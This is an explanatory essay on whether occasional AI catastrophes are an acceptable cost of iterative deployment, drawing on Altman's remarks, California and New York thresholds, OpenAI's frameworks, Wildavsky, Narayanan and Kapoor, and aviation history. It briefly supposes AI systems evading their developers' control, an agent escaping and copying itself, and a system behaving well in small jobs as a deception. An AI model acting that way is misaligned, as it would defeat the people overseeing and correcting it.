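# Whether a few catastrophes are an acceptable cost of deploying AI

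## What does it mean to call a few AI catastrophes acceptable?

AI companies release their systems in steps, each more capable than the last, before anyone knows all the ways the systems can fail. Some people who favour this approach expect serious harm along the way but still think society will benefit overall. Critics reply that a single failure of the wrong kind could outweigh the benefits of all the successes. Hardly anyone in this dispute says outright that a catastrophe would be acceptable. Readers tend to infer that position from remarks that make a narrower point, such as one by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

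"I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology," Altman said in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2025), the 8 October episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Erik Torenberg, a partner at the firm, had just asked how Altman's thinking about AI safety had changed. In a16z's transcript, Altman first says that AI has not yet produced a "really scary giant risk", but that this does not mean it never will. He finds it odd that billions of people talk to "the same brain". He then says he expects bad stuff to happen, as it did with earlier technologies. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, adds, "All the way back to fire." Altman agrees and says he thinks society will develop some guardrails.

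In the whole passage, Altman did not give a number of deaths, weigh the harm against the benefits, or say that society needed bad events in order to learn. He was less relaxed about models that become extremely superhuman. When Torenberg turned to regulation, Altman said that most of it probably has a lot of downside, but that he wanted "very careful safety testing" for those models because he could see many ways for them to go seriously wrong.

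Press accounts blurred some of this. Dataconomy tied the remark to deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people, which users were then making with OpenAI's video generator Sora; in the interview Altman had discussed deepfakes earlier, in answer to a different question. The headline of Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready* continues with the words "and that's okay?", which turns a forecast into something close to an endorsement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

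Still, Altman's remark assumes that society would survive the bad event, since people can build guardrails afterward only if they remain alive and in charge. In the interview, he offered little argument for this assumption beyond his general impression that people and societies adapt better than anyone expects.

### Unavoidable, outweighed or instructive

Someone who calls a few AI catastrophes acceptable may mean that nobody can prevent them all, that the benefits of AI outweigh them, or that they are useful because they teach people how to prevent worse ones. People often make these claims together, but each can be true while the others are false.

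An AI catastrophe can be unavoidable without being outweighed by the system's benefits or teaching engineers anything. Suppose an AI system runs a region's power grid, and one winter it makes an error that blacks out the region for a week and kills 200 people. Suppose also that no test short of real operation could have exposed the error, so any region using such a system will eventually have a similar blackout. The disaster was unavoidable once the region had adopted the system. But if the system only cuts electricity bills by one per cent, the benefits hardly outweigh 200 deaths, and if the blackout also wiped the system's records, engineers will learn nothing from it.

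In a different version of the case, grid failures killed 1,000 people a year before the AI system arrived, and the system ended them. The benefits far outweigh the 200 deaths. But the disaster was avoidable, because the operator skipped a routine test that would have caught the error. Nobody learned anything from it either, since every engineer in the business already knew about errors of this type.

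Or suppose that the operator skipped the test and the system saves very little money, but the official inquiry finds a previously unknown flaw, and other regions repair their grids in time. People learned something from this disaster, but it was still avoidable, because the skipped test would have revealed the same flaw. It also did more harm than good, unless the flaw would otherwise have killed more than 200 people elsewhere.

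The claims also need different evidence. Whether disasters are unavoidable depends on what engineers and regulators can do and on how fast companies deploy AI, which speakers often leave out. Some disasters may be unavoidable at today's pace but avoidable at half that pace. Showing that benefits outweigh disasters requires a common measure for both, and even if the benefits are greater, the people who died may not have been among those who stood to gain. The claim that people learn from disasters holds only if somebody finds out what went wrong and acts on it. Iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems so that experience with each one guides the safety work on the next, rests partly on this claim.

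Altman's remark is closest to the claim that disasters are unavoidable, but it is weaker because it only predicts them. A person can expect burglaries next year without thinking that nobody could prevent them.

Accepting a risk is also different from accepting a disaster. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to holding the model back if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. A company can do this without considering a catastrophe acceptable, just as a passenger can board a plane without thinking a crash would be fine.

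The difference between accepting a risk of catastrophe and accepting a catastrophe shrinks, however, as the risk is repeated. If 100 releases each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (the figures are invented), the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Anyone who approves all 100 knowing the odds has accepted that a catastrophe will probably happen, even though no single release looked reckless. So an author who never calls a catastrophe acceptable may still hold a view that implies tolerating one. Critics can fairly point this out if they present it as an implication rather than the author's stated view.

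### How bad is a catastrophe?

Lawmakers and companies have put numbers on the word, and the numbers differ a good deal.

Ordinary accidents are at the bottom of the scale. Neither California nor New York defines them in its law on frontier AI, the most capable class of models, but both laws have a category that covers incidents this small. Under the California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

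The same statute sets a much higher bar for a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds and clarifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

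Legislators chose the threshold of 50 and could have chosen another. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set it at more than 100 people. New York's original act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also used 100, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed amendments lowering the figure in March 2026. In both states, the threshold determines which dangers a developer has to assess, plan for and describe in public, not how much harm the public must accept.

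The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, reserves its strictest procedures for "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

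OpenAI works with two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the legal one, citing more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses. Its threshold for "severe harm" is at least 20 times higher in lives and 100 times higher in money. An AI failure that killed 500 people would far exceed either state's legal threshold for victims but would still fall short of "severe harm".

The most severe catastrophes are existential, meaning human extinction or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the term "catastrophic risk" for both existential risk and smaller disasters that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many individuals. The definition of severe harm that replaced it does not mention extinction, though extinction would qualify.

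| Level of harm | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | From one person injured to 50 dead or seriously injured | Up to $1 billion |
| Catastrophe, as California and New York define it | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
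| Existential catastrophe | All of humanity, dead or permanently without control of its future | No meaningful figure |

In ordinary usage, a catastrophe is an event that kills many people or does billions of dollars in damage, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation. Legal definitions are narrower because they also depend on how the harm comes about. The harm can come from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as building a biological weapon. It can also come from an accident, where a system does damage through a fault or mistake, or from misalignment, where a system acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by escaping their controls.

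In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators mention both "malicious uses and malfunctions". But their definition of catastrophic risk covers only a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The imaginary blackout that killed 200 people would probably not count, even if a frontier model ran the grid, because an accidental error fits none of these descriptions. The definition also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so a model that contributed to 4,000 deaths, 40 on each of 100 separate occasions, would never meet the threshold.

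### What "irreversible" leaves unclear

Nearly every serious accident is irreversible in a literal sense. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, nobody can bring her back, and her family will not feel that things have returned to normal. Critics of rapid deployment often say that some AI failures would be irreversible. Taken literally, that objection is easy for defenders of deployment to answer, because if irreversible loss were a sufficient reason to keep a technology off the market, it would rule out cars and most surgery as well as AI.

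The serious form of the objection concerns society as a whole. After a recoverable failure, society can still repair some of the damage, compensate survivors and change course, even though some losses, such as deaths, are permanent. An unrecoverable failure, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, would end society's ability to correct its course.

The death toll alone does not determine whether a failure is existential. A pandemic that killed several million people would far exceed the threshold for "severe harm", but governments, hospitals and laboratories could survive it and prepare better for the next one. People might also lose control of AI systems permanently without anyone dying that day. The casualty figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to its last row, existential catastrophe, which differs from the others in kind as well as in degree.

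"Loss of control" needs the same care as "irreversible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the phrase for the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment among the possible causes. A developer could lose control of one model for an afternoon, find it, switch it off and repair the damage. That failure would be recoverable, though in California it would be a reportable incident if it injured someone. A loss of control is unrecoverable only if it is permanent and reaches so far that nobody can undo it.

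Whether a catastrophe is recoverable also depends on who has to recover. If an AI failure destroyed a small country's institutions, its citizens might never recover, even as the rest of the world carried on and learned from it. In arguments about AI, recovery usually means humanity's recovery, which makes most disasters recoverable by definition and can hide how complete the loss is for the people who suffer them.

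The three claims about disasters differ further when applied to unrecoverable failures. An unrecoverable failure cannot teach a useful lesson, because anyone who understood the lesson would have no power to act on it. Such a failure could still be unavoidable, which would be a reason for alarm. It is harder to say whether any benefit could outweigh the chance of one.

Altman has since refused to accept one particular catastrophe, humanity's loss of control over its future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control. This position is compatible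 with what Altman said in 2025, provided that the "really bad stuff" he expected is recoverable.

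## Why do some people expect society to absorb AI's mistakes?

Altman expects society to develop guardrails after something bad happens, but he gave little argument for this. Others have argued for it at length. The oldest version of the argument comes from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote about chemicals and nuclear power and died in 1993. OpenAI defends its release policy with a similar argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

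People who expect society to absorb AI's mistakes believe that society learns to make a technology safe mainly by using it, and that it will have the chance to do so with AI. None of them calls a catastrophe acceptable.

### Safety as something to search for

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky attacked the assumption that decision-makers already know which choice is safe. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the book's opening page, where he invites readers to imagine safety as something largely unknown "for which society has to search". A rule that officials write to reduce a danger may increase it, and often nobody can tell in advance which it will do.

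Trial and error means acting on a limited scale, observing the harm and correcting it. Aaron Wildavsky contrasted this with "trial without error", which forbids trying anything until someone guarantees that it will do no harm. In Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, a broadcast interview with Michael Phillips, he said public policy already held new chemicals to that standard.

He objected that such a guarantee requires knowledge nobody has. To prevent a harm, officials must know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and which remedy would not make things worse. Wildavsky told Phillips that he had asked around and searched the literature for anyone who had predicted an important development of his lifetime, such as the computer revolution or feminism, and had found no one. He argued that officials who try to prevent everything will therefore spend money on dangers that never arrive, leaving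 the country poorer when an unexpected one does. His example was AIDS, which nobody predicted. Nobody could have had a remedy ready, but a country with a thriving biotechnology industry could start looking for one.

For this reason he usually preferred resilience to prevention. Resilience is the capacity to limit harm when it occurs, keep functioning and recover. It draws on resources that help against almost any danger. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list such resources: wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and organisational capacity. They argue that capitalist economies accumulate the most because so many people in them keep trying things, even though they often fail.

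Wildavsky built the argument on three ideas. His principle of uncertainty holds that some uncertainty always remains. His axiom of connectedness holds that the same objects and practices bring both benefit and harm. Chlorine keeps drinking water from making people ill, but it also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, so a city that banned it would be exchanging one danger for another. His rule of sacrifice holds that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, because a system whose parts never face danger cannot adapt to new dangers. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, the sociologist James Short (1990) reports that Wildavsky used this rule to criticise governments for rescuing large firms from failure.

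The name makes the rule sound like permission to let some people die for the rest. Wildavsky asked whether it meant that "specific individuals must give up their lives or limbs for a collective entity", and answered no. The parts have to face risks, but nobody has to accept being killed. That distinction is fair, but a society that runs thousands of risky trials will almost certainly still lose people, even though it picked none of them out. Wildavsky told Phillips that trial and error undoubtedly causes harm. He argued that society would lose more by standing still. Short objected that this compares total harm with total benefit and takes little account of whether they are shared fairly.

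Wildavsky thought people should prevent a harm when they know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that does no more damage than the harm itself, as they do with public-health measures. By that test, AI is a poor candidate for prevention because people know so little about what it will do. But the test doesn't account for how much people could lose. When he discussed genetically engineered organisms with Phillips, he noted that even the harshest critics thought a disaster unlikely, and he considered it foolish to give up large benefits in the next couple of decades for fear of one.

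Ten years before the book, Wildavsky had described an exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978). A society might trust its institutions so little, or think its surroundings so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Its people would then need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". The passage is about how governments make decisions and mentions no particular technology, but it raises a possibility that his later test leaves out.

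In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. His main evidence was that people had kept getting healthier while new hazards kept appearing, and he inferred from this that new technologies do more good than harm. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that governments deserve some of the credit for better health because they monitored it. The inference is also difficult to apply to AI because the historical record includes only errors that left someone alive to record them, so it could look reassuring until an error killed everyone.

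The rule of sacrifice also requires parts that fail separately. Short pointed out that backups protect a system only when one can fail without the others, and that the parts of large, tightly connected systems can bring each other down. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, AEI applied the rule to AI and concluded that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of safety because it lets parts of the system face risks. This reasoning works if companies make different mistakes, but if they all run copies of the same model, a single flaw could show up in all of them at once.

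### OpenAI's continuous world

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in 2025, calls this a "discontinuous" view. If it were right, people could only practice for AGI by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they deserve. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator, which it at first held back for fear of malicious use. It now believes in a "continuous world", where the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and releasing a model helps safety because people learn to make the next one safe by using the current one.

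Whether people see an AI release as reckless depends on how they expect AI to develop. OpenAI recalls that people who expected a sudden jump in AI's abilities saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

OpenAI had already set out much of this argument in a 2023 statement on AGI. It said it deployed less powerful versions of the technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and that a gradual transition would let people work out what they wanted while the stakes were relatively low. Like Wildavsky, it distrusted planning in advance because predictions are unreliable, and it said most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

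Both documents limit the policy. In 2023 OpenAI said that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for example if releases were empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. In 2025 it said that a model's risks might become unacceptable even given its benefits, in which case it would test the model in secure settings, restrict it to controlled environments or trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model.

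The 2025 text has more detail on what would replace an open release, but the 2023 statement went further on slowing down. It suggested that developers might one day need independent review before training a system, that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast their computing power grows, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important. Neither document specifies the point at which the change would come. For hard trade-offs, the 2025 text refers to the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

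OpenAI's case for learning from deployment therefore covers only failures that people can survive and study. The company acknowledges that some failures could be worse. In 2025 it listed consequences ranging from harm to one person, to painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

Even within those limits, the argument has a gap, because AI's abilities can improve steadily without harm rising steadily. The water behind a dam can rise a centimetre a day while the valley below stays dry, until the dam breaks. OpenAI itself expected in 2023 that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. In 2025 it warned that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones. If both statements are right, experience will become a less reliable guide as the systems become more powerful.

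OpenAI also earns money from its releases, which gives it a reason to favour the theory that releasing models is the safe choice, though this does not make the theory false. Short had a similar worry about Wildavsky, who assumed that corporations' short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. Short thought researchers had often found this assumption to be wrong.

### Will AI spread slowly enough?

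Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on what AI companies choose to do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. In their account, researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, which people and firms adopt. Use spreads through society as workplaces, habits and laws change. Research can speed up without making the later stages much faster.

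With electricity, the delay was nearly 40 years. Electric generators were widespread, but the large productivity gains came only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organised and trained workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and most of them relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for such caution is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, appeared to predict sepsis accurately in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its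 predictions had partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could enlarge each trial only as far as safety allowed. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because its practice games put no one at risk.

If they are right, AI will spread in steps small enough for people and rules to adjust. Adoption figures differ greatly depending on whether they measure access or use. By August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason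 at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. That figure rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Most American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12 per cent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

In May 2026 the American economy still looked much as those who expect society to absorb AI's mistakes had predicted. Derek Thompson, a journalist who questions the rest of their case, noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

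These figures are better evidence about jobs than about danger. Growth and unemployment would look the same if three power companies had just handed their controls to an AI system. Low percentages can also mean many people, since 1 per cent of 200 million users is 2 million. And Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people have lost the protection of a slow rollout. High prices and slow connections gave the first households online years to learn, whereas a new AI capability reaches users as soon as a company releases it. They think this makes diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still change slowly. That may be true of the benefits, but a model's flaws reach users as soon as the model does, and can hurt people who haven't otherwise changed how they work.

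Their forecast does not require AI research to slow down. Even if AI systems began to improve their own design, they argue, the main limits on the systems' power would be external: laws, institutions and the time it takes to test anything on people. In a note to the guide, they admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

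### What happens after an accident

Slow adoption gives people time to make AI safer, but they also need a motive to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of that motive to come from market pressure and the rest from regulation. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, disclosed information voluntarily and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and it was about to close when they wrote their essay. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude to safety, and the company had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny after critics accused it of using its customers as test subjects.

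Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better safety helped cause commercial success in these cases. Cruise's experience supports them, since a company without a licence cannot compete. But four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it is not yet clear what consequences Tesla will face for its approach.

Car crashes are also unusually easy to learn from because the damage is visible, investigators can usually identify the vehicle at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where critics have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills but researchers still disagree about their effects. Companies had little commercial reason to make their feeds safer, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media,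 so their optimism about accidents applies to only part of the technology.

They concede three further exceptions. Competition might be so valuable to companies that it overrides the usual pressures for safety. They answer that steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants went through similar races, and that these ended once regulators made companies pay for their own carelessness. (They leave military AI out of their analysis altogether.)

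Another exception is a company so large that it might "take down civilization with it" before its poor safety record puts it out of business. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They regard this concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident, and they want policy to keep control of AI dispersed. The concession is important because market discipline punishes companies only after they fail, which doesn't help if the first failure is too big to recover from.

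Finally, a small and obscure operator might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. Narayanan and Kapoor class this as misalignment, and they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that people would trust a system with major jobs only after it had performed reliably in minor ones, so a system that interpreted instructions dangerously literally would fail early. This argument is reassuring only if good behaviour in minor jobs is not a deception, which people who worry about deceptive systems do not take for granted.

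### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow adoption offers little protection against people who intend harm, because a criminal with a capable model doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in 2026, in a reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Thompson praised their original essay as one of the best pieces of writing on AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Some technologists, however, expect AI systems to build better AI systems, which would then build better ones themselves. Thompson cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who gave this a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2028.

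Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson accepts their view of jobs but is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He considers AI's risks abnormal because even its developers don't know of them before they emerge, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their argument about jobs is separate from their argument about misuse. The first depends on how fast AI spreads, while the second depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares.

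People who hold this view think defenders can gain the advantage by working at the places where an attack would do its damage, rather than in the model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, but an email filter, a well-designed browser and a trained employee can each stop the theft, whoever wrote the message. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps against would-be bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

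The best evidence for this view comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

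Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, such as by requiring licences or banning open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run). Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and that a country that relied on restrictions would be badly exposed once they failed. They are also wary of precaution, which means restricting an activity because of expected harm that has not yet been demonstrated. They do not reject it outright, but they want a stronger justification when the restriction falls on companies that did not cause the harm, or when a government bypasses its normal procedures. They accept that limiting access for a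 short time could help defenders prepare.

This reply leaves at least part of Thompson's worry unanswered, because recovery from computer worms is weak evidence about recovery from pandemics. People who have already caught an engineered virus can't be sent an overnight fix the way a software company's customers can.

The reply also depends on governments doing a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are badly defended, and that the change will not be smooth by default. They report progress in several industries, but they describe the US government as poor at the coordination that resilience requires. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. Their optimism about misuse is about what governments could achieve, and they are not confident that governments will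 achieve it.

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" also acknowledges a conflict in its own proposals. Making capable models widely available would strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The essay advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

### What has to be true for society to learn in time

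Wildavsky, OpenAI, and Narayanan and Kapoor trust different safeguards, but they all describe roughly the same process. Something goes wrong, people find out why, they correct it, and the next system is safer. For this to work with AI, four conditions have to hold:

- Early failures are limited.
- People notice the failures and trace them to their cause.
- Correction is faster than the growth of the danger.
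- Lessons carry over to later systems.

Early failures must be limited enough that society can still respond afterwards. Wildavsky, quoted by Short, wrote that one must sample the unknown "in small doses", and OpenAI wants people to learn while the stakes are low. This is a weak requirement, because a failure that killed 100,000 people would meet it if society could still repair the damage and change course. It is most doubtful that failures will stay within this limit when many organisations depend on the same model, or when an attacker chooses how much harm to cause.

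People also have to notice a failure and trace it to its cause. They can do this with a car crash, but they have had much less success with the harms of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it misses whatever journalists do not cover. Harms that nobody traces continue and add up. This creates accumulative risk, the risk that many separate harms together wear down society until it can no longer recover. Narayanan and Kapoor take such slow damage very seriously but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence.

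Whether society can correct a mistake quickly enough depends on how fast the danger grows. Hypothetically, if the number of people exposed to a faulty system doubles every three months and engineers need one month to find and repair the fault, exposure grows by about a quarter in the meantime. If the correction depends on a legislature that needs a year, exposure reaches 16 times its original level. Slow diffusion lengthens the doubling time, which makes ordinary accidents much easier to correct in time. It helps less with misuse, where defenders have to keep pace with attackers.

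Finally, lessons from one AI system have to carry over to the next, or people must work out how to make each new system safe from scratch. Some lessons will carry over more easily than others. A hospital that has learned to repair its software quickly is safer whatever model an attacker uses, but a developer that has learned how to correct one model's behaviour may find that the method does not work on a model trained differently.

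## Did other dangerous technologies become safer through their accidents?

Commercial aviation is the best historical example of a technology that became safer as people studied its failures. Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate was one death for every 13.7 million boardings, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

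IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts fatal accidents per flight instead, and that rate also fell, from one in every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in every 5.6 million in 2021–25. Still, 394 people died on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, and 241 of them were on one Air India flight.

Crashes contributed to the improvement because investigators became good at finding their causes. In early 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. British government engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal split. They found that repeated pressure changes had been cracking the cabin at the corners of its openings. Later design rules required manufacturers to show that an airframe could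 survive such cracks until someone found them.

It helps that investigators don't answer to the people they may have to criticise. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can fault the Federal Aviation Administration, which does. Internationally, the Chicago Convention obliges countries to investigate accidents and report on them, but the International Air Transport Association found that only 63 per cent of reports from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's requirements. The figure ranged from 19 per cent in Africa to 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States.

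Nobody can tell from the death rates how much of the improvement came from crashes. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and rigorous work by regulators and investigators, and engineers might have developed some of this without a disaster. Lessons also spread slowly between countries. Passengers in the group of countries with the worst records died 36.5 times as often per boarding as those in the best group, even though the safer countries' methods are not secret.

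### Two crashes, five months apart

Even the aviation industry sometimes fails to learn from a crash in time to prevent the next one. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, played a key role in both crashes. Boeing had added it because the model's larger engines made the plane unstable in some situations. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that one faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS. On the Lion Air plane, that sensor was off by 21 degrees.

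Boeing had known about some of the danger for years. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Its employees also knew that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing had a financial interest in claiming that pilots of the previous model needed little retraining, because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably.

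The first crash should have revealed all this. But in February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two senior members of the committee that the crash was a "one off", and blamed the pilots. The FAA had estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, according to a risk analysis the committee made public that December. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019, seven months after the second crash.

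Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that the committee also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". People had a visible accident, a wreck to examine and much of the relevant evidence, but did not act in time to prevent the second crash, which killed 157 more people. The industry did learn after that. Regulators grounded the plane, and in January 2020 Boeing recommended the simulator training it had spent years trying to avoid.

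### Making errors bearable first

Airlines can rely on learning from crashes partly because each one kills a few hundred people at most. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) examined how Americans had managed technologies whose errors could be much worse. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer, and global warming. They began by assuming that the government had managed these risks badly, and were surprised to find what they considered an intelligent process.

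Pesticides come closest to plain trial and error. American farmers began spraying arsenic compounds on crops in the 1860s and 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists confirmed the cause by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual. By the 1890s, experts were advising farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchard owners, who needed the bees, quickly followed the advice.

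Other errors took much longer to notice. By the 1920s, some orchard soils held more than 40 times the natural concentration of arsenic, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. It took about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT. Morone and Woodhouse still concluded that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation earlier, because each discovery led to less persistent chemicals or tighter limits. But they thought the harm had been substantial and perhaps partly irreversible. More than 60,000 chemicals were in use, and Congress no longer wanted to wait for victims before acting. In 1976 it required manufacturers to notify the government at least 90 days before producing a new chemical.

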